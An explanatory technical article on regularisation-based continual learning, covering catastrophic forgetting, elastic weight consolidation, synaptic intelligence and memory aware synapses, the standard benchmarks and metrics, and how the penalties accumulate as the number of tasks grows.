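# How regularisation-based continual learning loses retention as the number of tasks grows

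## Sequential training, forgetting and how both are measured

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in stages. Usually, a neural network trains on a task sequence, a series of datasets or environments taken in turn, without returning to earlier data. In ordinary networks, training on later tasks sharply reduces performance on earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Regularisation-based methods try to limit this by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty rises as the network moves away from its state after the earlier tasks, and computing it requires no stored data.

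To add new data to a model, industrial teams often retrain it from scratch on everything, which takes a lot of computation, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. A regularisation penalty that prevented forgetting would avoid most of that computation. It is harder to tell whether such a penalty still works after fifty or a hundred tasks than after five, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

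In 1986, Hinton and colleagues supposed that the many small weight changes from learning a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found instead that a small network's performance on one set of items fell drastically after even a little training on a second set. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect "catastrophic" because people forget far less under similar conditions.

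### Why training on a new task overwrites an old one

At each training step, gradient descent takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change) and moves the weights a little the other way. While the network trains on task B, every example comes from B, so the loss on task A does not affect the updates. Weights that A depends on move in whatever direction lowers the loss on B, even if this raises the loss on A. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) gave this explanation of forgetting in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

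A short calculation gives the size of the damage. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the two losses. One small step of size $\eta$ against $g_B$ changes the loss on A by about

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, g_A^\top g_B .$$

The loss on A rises if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions and falls if they agree. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) starts from this formula and strips from each update the part that lies along stored gradients of old tasks. At the end of training on A, however, $g_A$ is close to zero, and the curvature of A's loss takes over. If training on B moves the weights by a total of $\Delta$, then

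$$\Delta L_A \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_A\, \Delta ,$$

where $H_A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. An invented case with two weights makes the point. Let A's curvature be 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second. Moving the first weight by one unit raises A's loss by 5; moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.05. Plain training on B makes no distinction between the two, and most regularisation-based methods are attempts to supply one.

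*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the same expansion to analyse forgetting. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves that the formula is exact in a restricted setting: squared loss, a linear output layer that can fit task A perfectly, and frozen layers beneath it. When every layer trains, the curvature changes between the old weights and the new ones, so Störk has to average it along the path. In deep networks, a prediction that fixed the curvature at its starting value had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the actual forgetting, which is a concern for methods whose penalty measures curvature once and then stores it.

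A network that forgets one task while learning a second can learn both if their examples are mixed together, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, so lack of capacity does not explain forgetting over short sequences. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) illustrates the problem with a map of the two tasks' losses. Gradient descent on the second task ends at a point that is good for that task and poor for the first, although a nearby point is good for both. A regularisation penalty is meant to steer training towards that nearby point.

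Such a point need not exist. In Störk's setting, B costs A nothing if the weights can reach B's solution by moving only in directions that A's data never activate. If the two tasks share an active direction and need different values along it, some loss is unavoidable. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) reach a similar picture in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, where they follow individual features, the directions in a layer's activity that encode particular patterns. In their toy model, a feature that B never activates receives no gradient and stays as it was, while a feature that both tasks use with opposite effects on the answer suffers most. (Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, spoils the first half of this result, because it fades unused features too.)

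The number of tasks matters even before any penalty is added. If each task occupies its own set of feature directions, the free directions eventually run out. According to Störk, some loss of performance becomes unavoidable when the number of tasks multiplied by the directions each one occupies reaches the total number of feature dimensions. With 500 dimensions and 10 directions per task, that would happen at the fiftieth task.

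### The penalty and its price

The methods share one general objective:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current task, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, which sets how much $R$ counts relative to $L_{\text{new}}$.

One family of penalties acts on the weights:

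$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

The stored values $\theta_i^*$ form the anchor, usually the weights at the end of the previous task, and $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, an estimate of how much earlier tasks depend on it. EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI; Zenke and colleagues) both have this form and differ mainly in how they compute the importance. The other family penalises differences between the network's current outputs and those of a saved copy of the old network on the same inputs. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses the new task's own inputs for this. Names for the two families vary; *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) calls the weight penalties "prior-focused" and the output penalties "data-focused".

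A weight penalty controls behaviour only indirectly, since the link between a network's weights and what it computes is complicated and each weight's importance is hard to estimate. An output penalty controls behaviour directly, but only on the inputs it is applied to, which may not resemble the old tasks' inputs. De Lange and colleagues add that soft penalties of either kind may fail to keep training within the region that suits earlier tasks, especially over long task sequences.

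Even a penalty that measures the old task's loss exactly cannot minimise the loss on both tasks if they need different values of the same weight. Suppose a single weight $w$ has loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ on task A and $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$ on task B, and the penalty is A's true loss multiplied by $\lambda$. Training on B then settles at $w = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$ the loss is 0.5 on A and zero on B, with $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.125 on each, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is 0.005 on A and 0.405 on B.

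Retention, how much of the performance reached on a task remains after later tasks, conflicts with plasticity, the network's remaining ability to learn a new one. Most authors call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) showed it in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* by plotting the lowest error their networks reached on a new task for each level of error on an old one. *Affect and Effect* (2026) examines emotion recognition from brain recordings of one person after another. Gradients from successive people still interfered under EWC, and the study warns that limiting changes to weights important to two dissimilar people can degrade learning on the second.

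Zero forgetting is not obviously the right target either. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found the same trade-off in networks whose data did not change over time, and a moderate amount of forgetting went with more efficient learning. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that researchers have to assess retention and plasticity together, since a method can preserve old abilities simply by restricting new learning.

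### Three benchmarks and three test conditions

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few artificial task sequences. MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Zenke and colleagues paired consecutive digits (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on), while van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias drew the pairs at random for each run in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022).

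Split CIFAR-100 applies the same idea to small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias divided the classes into ten tasks of ten, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used twenty tasks of five.

Every task in permuted MNIST uses all ten digits, but each task has its own random shuffle of pixel positions, which is the same for every image in the task. Goodfellow and colleagues used two such tasks. van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, used ten, after padding the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used twenty, with only 1,000 training examples per task. Split MNIST allows at most five two-digit tasks, but the number of possible shuffles is practically unlimited, so permuted MNIST is the easy choice for longer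 sequences. It is also the least realistic of the three benchmarks, and by 2022 researchers had largely dropped it for being too artificial.

Two tests can use the same images in the same order and still be very different. Suppose a network has trained on split MNIST, one pair of digits at a time from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9, and is then tested on a handwritten 2.

In task-incremental learning, each test image comes with the identity of its task, so for an image from the second pair the network only has to decide between 2 and 3. The network usually has multiple heads, meaning a separate output layer for each task, and the evaluation of that image uses only the second head.

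In domain-incremental learning, the model is not told which task a test example comes from, but all tasks share the same labels. Here the two labels are "first of its pair" and "second of its pair". The right answer for a 2 is "first", as it is for a 0, 4, 6 or 8, so the model is in effect deciding whether the digit is even or odd. It uses one head with two outputs for every task.

In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten digits, using a single head with ten outputs, and the right answer is "2". Guessing succeeds one time in ten, compared with one in two under the other conditions. The network must also tell a 2 from a 1, although it never saw both in the same stage of training. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suspect that penalties alone are ill suited to this, since preserving the distinction between 0 and 1 while learning the one between 2 and 3 does not teach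 the network to compare digits from different pairs.

Permuted MNIST can also be used under all three conditions. In the first, the model is given the pixel permutation and predicts the digit. In the second, it predicts the digit without being given the permutation. In the third, it predicts both. A reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows which condition was used.

### Reading an accuracy matrix

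Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed collecting these figures in a matrix, with one row for each stage of training and one column for each task. For a sequence of $T$ tasks, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}.$$

They paired it with backward transfer, the mean of $a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}$ over all tasks but the last, which is negative when later training has lowered average performance on earlier tasks.

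Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, preferred to measure loss from the best accuracy a task had ever reached. Their forgetting for task $j$ is

$$f_j = \max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j},$$

and the overall figure is the mean over the first $T-1$ tasks. The two measures can disagree. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks runs 70, 80, 60 and 50 per cent as training proceeds. Forgetting is 30 points, while backward transfer records a loss of only 20, because it ignores the rise to 80.

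For the opposite failure they defined intransigence, the shortfall in learning a new task:

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k},$$

where $a_k^*$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference network trained on the data of tasks 1 to $k$ together. These measures remain in use. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports average accuracy and backward transfer, and *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (2025) reports forgetting beside intransigence. One thing they miss is how fast a network would recover an old task from a few examples, a gap that *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) tries to fill.

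Average accuracy alone can conceal almost everything of interest. Take four two-way tasks, on each of which guessing scores 50 per cent and the reference network scores 95. The figures below are invented. The first method has a weak penalty:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | | |
| Task 2 | 70 | 95 | | |
| Task 3 | 55 | 75 | 95 | |
| Task 4 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 95 |

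The second has a strong one:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | | |
| Task 2 | 94 | 75 | | |
| Task 3 | 94 | 74 | 60 | |
| Task 4 | 93 | 73 | 59 | 55 |

Both last rows average 70 per cent. Under the weak penalty, the network learned every task fully, so it had no shortfall, but it then lost 45, 35 and 20 points on the first three tasks, an average forgetting of 33 points, and retained nothing of task 1. Under the strong penalty, forgetting averages less than 2 points, but the shortfall rises from 0 on task 1 to 20, 35 and 40 points on the next three, an average of 24, and the network barely learned task 4.

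If no task improves after its own training ends, average accuracy equals the reference accuracy, minus the average shortfall, minus $(T-1)/T$ times the average forgetting. This gives 95 − 0 − 25 = 70 for the weak penalty and 95 − 23.75 − 1.25 = 70 for the strong one.

If the strongly penalised sequence is extended to twenty tasks, and the network learns each new task to 55 per cent accuracy and loses no more accuracy on any task, average accuracy falls to 58 per cent, not far above guessing. Average forgetting also falls, to about a quarter of a percentage point, so anyone who looked only at forgetting would rate the method nearly perfect.

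## How elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence protect weights

The derivations of EWC and SI both start from a network that has finished one task, A, and is about to start a second, B. Both methods add a quadratic penalty for moving each weight away from its value after task A, scaled by the weight's importance. If every weight had the same importance, the penalty would restrict them all equally, and the network would retain task A largely by failing to learn task B. EWC calculates a weight's importance from the curvature of task A's loss at the point where training stopped. SI builds it up during training, from how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss.

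### EWC: the posterior after task A becomes the prior for task B

EWC treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose the loss is the negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct answers, as in ordinary classification. If the two datasets $D_A$ and $D_B$ are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A).$$

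The term $\log p(D_B \mid \theta)$ is minus the loss on B, computed from B's data. Training can ignore the last term because it does not depend on the weights. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrects a small error in the original paper's version of this term, but the error has no practical effect. That leaves $p(\theta \mid D_A)$, the posterior after task A, or the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. It is used as the prior would be in ordinary Bayesian inference. With the exact posterior, one could discard A's data, train on B, and still solve the same problem as training on both tasks together.

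For a real network, nobody can write this posterior down in a usable form. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021), a tutorial, explains the standard way round this, the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Training on A ended at weights $\theta_A^*$, where $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$ has a local minimum and its gradient is zero. The leading term of a Taylor expansion around that point is therefore the quadratic one:

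$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac12 (\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_A^*) + \text{constant}.$$

This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with mean $\theta_A^*$ and precision (inverse variance) $H$. Where the precision is high, task A's data tightly constrain the weight. The approximation assumes that the posterior is smooth and has one main peak near the solution that training found.

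The matrix $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. EWC first replaces the curvature with the Fisher information, whose diagonal entry for weight $i$ is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to task A by taking inputs from that task, sampling labels from the network's own predictions, and averaging the squared gradient of the labels' log-probability with respect to the weight. Near a good solution, this average matches the second derivative of the loss, but it needs only first derivatives and can never be negative.

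A network with a single weight $w$ shows how squared gradients can measure curvature. The network answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". Its average square is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is also the second derivative of the loss. The importance is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) both aim to fix this weakness.

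EWC then keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and sets the rest to zero. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes this to the amount of computation the full matrix requires. The diagonal approximation treats the effect of changing each weight on task A as independent of the other weights. If performance on A depends on two weights only through their sum, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount without affecting A, but EWC still penalises both changes.

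Strictly, the Fisher information should carry a factor of $N_A$, the number of training examples in task A, because it is an average and the posterior adds up all the examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced this factor with a free setting, the penalty strength $\lambda$, and so arrived at the loss they use in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \tfrac12 F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2 .$$

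The method must store an anchor and an importance for each weight, in addition to the weight itself. The computation needed for the importances grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of training examples.

### A worked example with two weights

Return to the two weights with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 on task A. Suppose that both ended task A at 0, so that each has its anchor there, and that EWC has measured their importances correctly as 10 and 0.1. Set $\lambda$ to 1, and let the new task's loss be $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ for each weight, so that B alone would move both to 1. For a weight with importance $F$, training now minimises

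$$\tfrac12 (w-1)^2 + \tfrac12 F w^2,$$

which has its minimum at $w = 1/(1+F)$. The important weight settles at $1/11$, or about 0.09, and the unimportant one at $1/1.1$, or about 0.91.

The table compares this with no penalty and with a penalty that spreads the same total importance evenly over the two weights. The loss on B is 1 at the anchor, before any training on B.

| Penalty | Important weight | Unimportant weight | Loss on B | Rise in loss on A |
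|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal importances of 5.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| EWC, importances 10 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

EWC does better than the even penalty on both tasks because it penalises changes more heavily in the weight that matters more to A. The example favours EWC because A's loss is exactly quadratic, the two weights do not interact, and the importances are exactly right.

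The pull on a weight is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)$. It is zero when training on B begins and grows in proportion to the weight's distance from its old value. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, compare it to a spring whose stiffness is the weight's importance, which is why the method is called "elastic". No weight is frozen, and a steady enough gradient from the new task will move even an important one.

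Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected a solution to B to exist close to $\theta_A^*$, because large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well. This is reasonable for a second task, but it gives little indication of how many tasks can have solutions in the same region.

### SI: dividing the fall in the loss among the weights

SI measures importance while the network trains on task A. If weight $k$ moves by a small amount $\delta_k$ when its gradient is $g_k$, the loss changes by about $g_k\delta_k$. Adding up these products over all the weights and all the steps from $t_0$ to $t_1$ gives the total change in the loss. In continuous time the sum is a path integral:

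$$L(\theta(t_1)) - L(\theta(t_0)) = \sum_k \int_{t_0}^{t_1} g_k(t)\,\theta_k'(t)\,dt = -\sum_k \omega_k .$$

Each $\omega_k$ is one weight's contribution to the fall in the loss, and the minus sign makes it positive for a weight whose movement reduced the loss. In code it is a running total, so if a weight has gradient 2 and the optimiser changes it by −0.01, its total goes up by 0.02.

The shares alone would be a poor measure of importance, since a weight can collect a large share by travelling a long way down a gentle slope. Zenke and colleagues therefore divide by the square of $\Delta_k$, the weight's net displacement during the task:

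$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}.$$

The small constant $\xi$, the damping term, stops the ratio from blowing up when a weight ends close to where it started. While training on task B, the network minimises

$$\tilde L_B(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + c\sum_k \Omega_k\,(\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the weight's value at the end of task A and $c$ is the penalty strength.

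The penalty is a surrogate loss, a stand-in for the loss on A, which the network can no longer compute. Zenke and colleagues choose the quadratic that has its minimum at A's final weights and gives the same fall in loss over the same displacement as training on A did. For the weight with curvature 10, A's loss is $5w^2$. If training moved it from 1 to 0, the loss fell by 5 over a squared displacement of 1, so without damping $\Omega = 5$. With $c = 1$ the penalty is then $5w^2$, the same as A's loss. The other weight gets $\Omega = 0.05$ in the same way, and the two weights settle at 0.09 and 0.91, as under EWC.

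When many weights interact, the path integral matches the curvature less exactly. For a quadratic loss, Zenke and colleagues prove that it recovers the curvature, up to a scale factor, when the Hessian is diagonal, when the Hessian has curvature in only one direction, or when the result is averaged over random starting points. For other losses, the curvature changes along the path and no simple relation holds, though they observed that their importance values correlated with measures taken at the endpoint.

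The damping term can make an important weight look unimportant if the weight was already nearly right when the task began. This matters for networks that start from pretrained weights. Suppose the important weight had started at 0.1 instead of 1. The loss would have fallen by 0.05 over a squared displacement of 0.01, so the ratio would still be 5 without damping. With $\xi = 0.001$ it drops to about 4.5, and with $\xi = 0.1$ to about 0.45. Zenke and colleagues used the smaller value on split MNIST and the larger on permuted MNIST.

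SI has a practical advantage over EWC because it reuses gradients that training already computes. EWC needs a separate pass over task A's data at the end of the task, and calculating the Fisher exactly takes more computation with every output class. If SI computed the path integral exactly, setting $c = 1$ would give old and new tasks equal weight. Noise in the gradients inflates the running totals, so $c$ usually has to be smaller.

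### Memory aware synapses and the link to the Fisher information

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, proposed a measure that does not involve the loss at all. In memory aware synapses (MAS), a weight is important if a small change to it changes the network's output. Over $N$ inputs $x_n$, with $f$ denoting the output,

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_n;\theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right| .$$

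Squaring and summing the outputs first means each input needs one backward pass instead of one per output. The penalty is again quadratic and anchored at the previous task's weights. The formula contains no labels, so it can be computed on any unlabelled data the network receives in use.

Aljundi and colleagues used this freedom to protect less of what the network had learned. In a sequence of eight object-recognition tasks that began with a flower dataset, they computed the weights' importance from a single species of flower. Forgetting was 2 per cent on that species, against 8 per cent on the whole flower dataset, and accuracy on the last task reached 84 per cent instead of 69. Most of the network's plasticity had evidently been used up protecting knowledge that a user interested only in that species would not need.

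The three measures have quite different motivations, but Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found them nearly equivalent. SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

SI's importance scores are related to the Fisher information because of an accident of implementation. Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which gives $g + \sigma$, the true gradient plus noise. SI uses the same batch to move the weight and to measure the slope, so with plain gradient descent each step adds something proportional to $(g+\sigma)^2$. The average of this term is $g^2$ plus the variance of the noise. The path integral should contain no variance term, and Benzing measured the resulting bias at five to six times the size of the unbiased part. Zenke and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each step by the square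 root of a running average of squared gradients. A sum of squared gradients divided by that root is roughly proportional to the root itself. Since the running average is a common approximation to the Fisher information, SI's scores roughly follow the square root of the Fisher information.

To find out which part does the work, Benzing built a version of SI that uses two independent batches, which removes the bias, and another that keeps nothing but the bias. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, after ten permuted-MNIST tasks and after six tasks made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

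| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, bias removed | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Measuring each weight's importance from gradient noise alone protects the network as well as SI does, while using an accurate estimate of the path integral protects it less well. Larger batches contain less noise, and with batches of 2,048 examples SI fell, as expected, to 96.2 and 70.0 per cent. A variant that directly measures the root of the squared gradients stayed at 97.1 and 74.4 per cent with the same batch size.

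Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to it. When the network classifies confidently, this sensitivity is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability. If noise dominates that gradient, its average absolute value is proportional to the square root of its average square, which is the square root of the Fisher information. Benzing found that MAS and this square root had a correlation of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and nearly 1 on CIFAR.

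Taking the square root reduces the ratio between importances. Importances of 10 and 0.1 become about 3.2 and 0.32, so with $\lambda = 1$ the two example weights settle at 0.24 and 0.76 instead of 0.09 and 0.91. Benzing knew of no theoretical justification for using the root here, and the accuracies suggest that it makes little difference over six or ten tasks. The link between SI and the Fisher also weakened from the second CIFAR task onwards, where a strong penalty was already influencing the training path.

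### The founding experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, using fully connected networks and the same set of labels for every task. On three tasks, a network trained with plain gradient descent forgot the first permutation as it learned the next ones. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network did well on all three. Over ten tasks, they compared EWC with gradient descent plus dropout, which switches off random units during training. As tasks were added, average accuracy fell steadily with dropout but only modestly with EWC.

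In the ten-task test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used early stopping to give the dropout baseline its best chance. They ended training on a task if the error on validation images from all permutations seen so far rose for more than five steps, then restored the weights that had performed best on those images. Held-out data from old tasks therefore helped decide when to stop, and a learner with no access to old data could not use this rule.

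"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" also compares the Fisher information of different tasks layer by layer to see whether they shared weights. Two tasks that differed in only a small square of pixels relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still overlapped in the layers near the output. EWC apparently accommodated each new permutation by giving it its own part of the early layers, which a network of fixed size can do for only a limited number of tasks.

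The second test used Atari games, ten at a time, drawn from 19 that a standard game-playing network could learn to human level. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to a cap of 1 for human level, so the maximum total was 10. A single network learned to play several games with EWC, whereas the total stayed below 1 without it.

This was a harder problem than shuffled digits, but it did not test retention alone. The agent returned to the same games several times, so it could relearn what it had lost. It also kept a short-term replay memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters in every layer, and the penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of play. The result shows that EWC helps as part of a larger system.

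Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported that their agent fell short of the total score that ten separately trained networks would have reached. To find out why, they trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that fell mainly on weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher information did help identify which weights mattered. They then restricted the noise to directions that, according to the Fisher information, should not affect the output at all, but the score dropped about as much as it had under the noise aimed at low-importance weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Training on each later task can freely change those weights, so the error has more chances to do damage in a longer sequence.

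The 2017 journal version of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* adds a small experiment that tests the effect of sequence length more directly. A linear network with 1,000 weights learned random patterns one after another. When the number of patterns was close to the number of weights, EWC retained a larger share of the patterns than plain gradient descent did. Beyond that point, EWC did worse. Its importance values grow with every pattern, which slows learning, and once the network is full, protecting old patterns hinders learning new ones.

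Zenke and colleagues tested SI on three task sequences, including split MNIST and permuted MNIST. After training on all five split-MNIST tasks, each with its own output head, a network without the penalty performed at chance on the first two tasks, while SI lost only a little accuracy. On ten permuted-MNIST tasks, SI came close to the accuracy of a network trained on all the tasks at once, and its accuracy was similar to the published results for EWC.

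The third sequence began with all of CIFAR-10, ten classes of colour photographs, and continued with five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. The convolutional network again had a separate head for each task. Without the penalty, the network was less accurate on older tasks. With SI, accuracy was similar across all six tasks and higher than without the penalty on all but the last. On the five CIFAR-100 tasks, the network trained with SI also matched or beat networks trained from scratch on a single task, so it was still benefiting from what it had learned earlier.

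Separate heads make both split benchmarks task-incremental, and none of the three sequences had more than ten tasks.

### A replication over ten tasks

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the MNIST experiments in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They added rotated MNIST, in which each task turns the digits by a further 10 degrees, from 0 to 90. Their networks had two hidden layers of 400 units and used batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer. The original experiments may not have used batch normalisation.

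Early stopping left most tasks with only about two epochs (passes through the data) of effective training. The validation set contained all earlier tasks, so forgetting alone was enough to raise the error and trigger the stop. A network that barely trains on new tasks will not forget much, whatever its penalty, so Loke and colleagues ran the ten tasks again with a fixed ten epochs each.

On rotated MNIST, EWC did noticeably better than plain gradient descent, both on the first task and on all tasks together. On permuted MNIST, EWC was clearly better only on the first task. Plain gradient descent forgot little and learned new tasks well, so its overall accuracy was similar to EWC's. Loke and colleagues did not match the original paper's accuracy. They did not know why, but suspected differences in tuning or architecture, or undisclosed training details.

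Loke and colleagues also set $\lambda$ far from the value the Bayesian derivation gives. If the loss on B is an average over examples, as in most code, that value is $N_A/N_B$, or 1 for tasks of equal size. They used 10,000 or 20,000 in their final three-task runs, and very high values sometimes made training diverge. The Fisher estimate can explain part of such a gap, since its scale depends on how the code computes it.

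The replication supports the original claim that EWC protects early tasks. It gives weaker support to the claim that EWC greatly improves average accuracy, even at ten tasks, because that improvement depends on how much the baseline forgets.

Neither method's derivation extends to ten tasks. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest only adding a second penalty or merging the two into one. Huszár showed that separate penalties no longer follow from the Bayesian argument once there is a third task. Zenke and colleagues add up each weight's importance over all earlier tasks. They state that their motivation for the surrogate loss "only holds in the case of two tasks", and they rely on experiments for longer sequences.

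## How the penalty grows as tasks are added

From the third task on, the penalty has to protect more than one earlier task. Researchers have combined the earlier tasks in three ways, which differ in where the anchor lies and in how long a task's importance values last. The three can give almost the same results over a few tasks, but over a hundred tasks the choice can determine whether the network still learns anything new.

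Original EWC gives every earlier task its own penalty, with its own importances and its own anchor. While training on task $T$, the network minimises

$$L_T(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t<T}\sum_i F_{t,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{t,i})^2 .$$

Huszár proposed a correction that adds up the importances and keeps only the latest anchor:

$$L_T(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_{t<T} F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i-\theta^*_{T-1,i})^2 .$$

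SI and MAS normally work this way too, with their own importance measures in place of the Fisher information. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, introduced online EWC, which also keeps only the latest anchor but shrinks the running total before adding each new task's importance:

$$\tilde F_{T,i} = \gamma\,\tilde F_{T-1,i} + F_{T,i} .$$

The decay $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is 1 the total is Huszár's plain sum. The name "online EWC" now covers both the decayed sum and the plain one. For example, *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses a decay of 1, after rescaling each task's importances to the same average size.

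Using a separate anchor for each task makes the penalty as stiff as using a single anchor without decay. The sum of several quadratics in one weight is another quadratic. Its curvature is the sum of their curvatures, and its lowest point is the importance-weighted average of the anchors. Original EWC could therefore store one total importance and one averaged anchor per weight, rather than a new set for every task. Its penalty differs from that of Huszár's rule only in where the lowest point lies.

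### Why separate anchors count early tasks repeatedly

Huszár takes the Bayesian derivation of EWC one task further. With tasks A and B finished and task C about to start, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B, D_C) = \log p(D_C \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) + \text{constant}.$$

The network needs an approximation to the second term, the posterior after A and B, but it no longer has A's data. It does have the function that it minimised while training on B, which already approximates the negative logarithm of that posterior:

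$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{A,i}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2 .$$

Training on B ended at a minimum of this function, $\theta^*_B$, so the Laplace approximation applies there as it did after task A. The loss on B contributes a curvature of about $\lambda F_{B,i}$, with $\lambda$ again standing in for the number of examples. The penalty for A is a quadratic, so its curvature is $\lambda F_{A,i}$ everywhere, including at $\theta^*_B$. The result is a single penalty,

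$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (F_{A,i}+F_{B,i})\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i})^2 ,$$

and repeating the argument for each later task gives the general rule.

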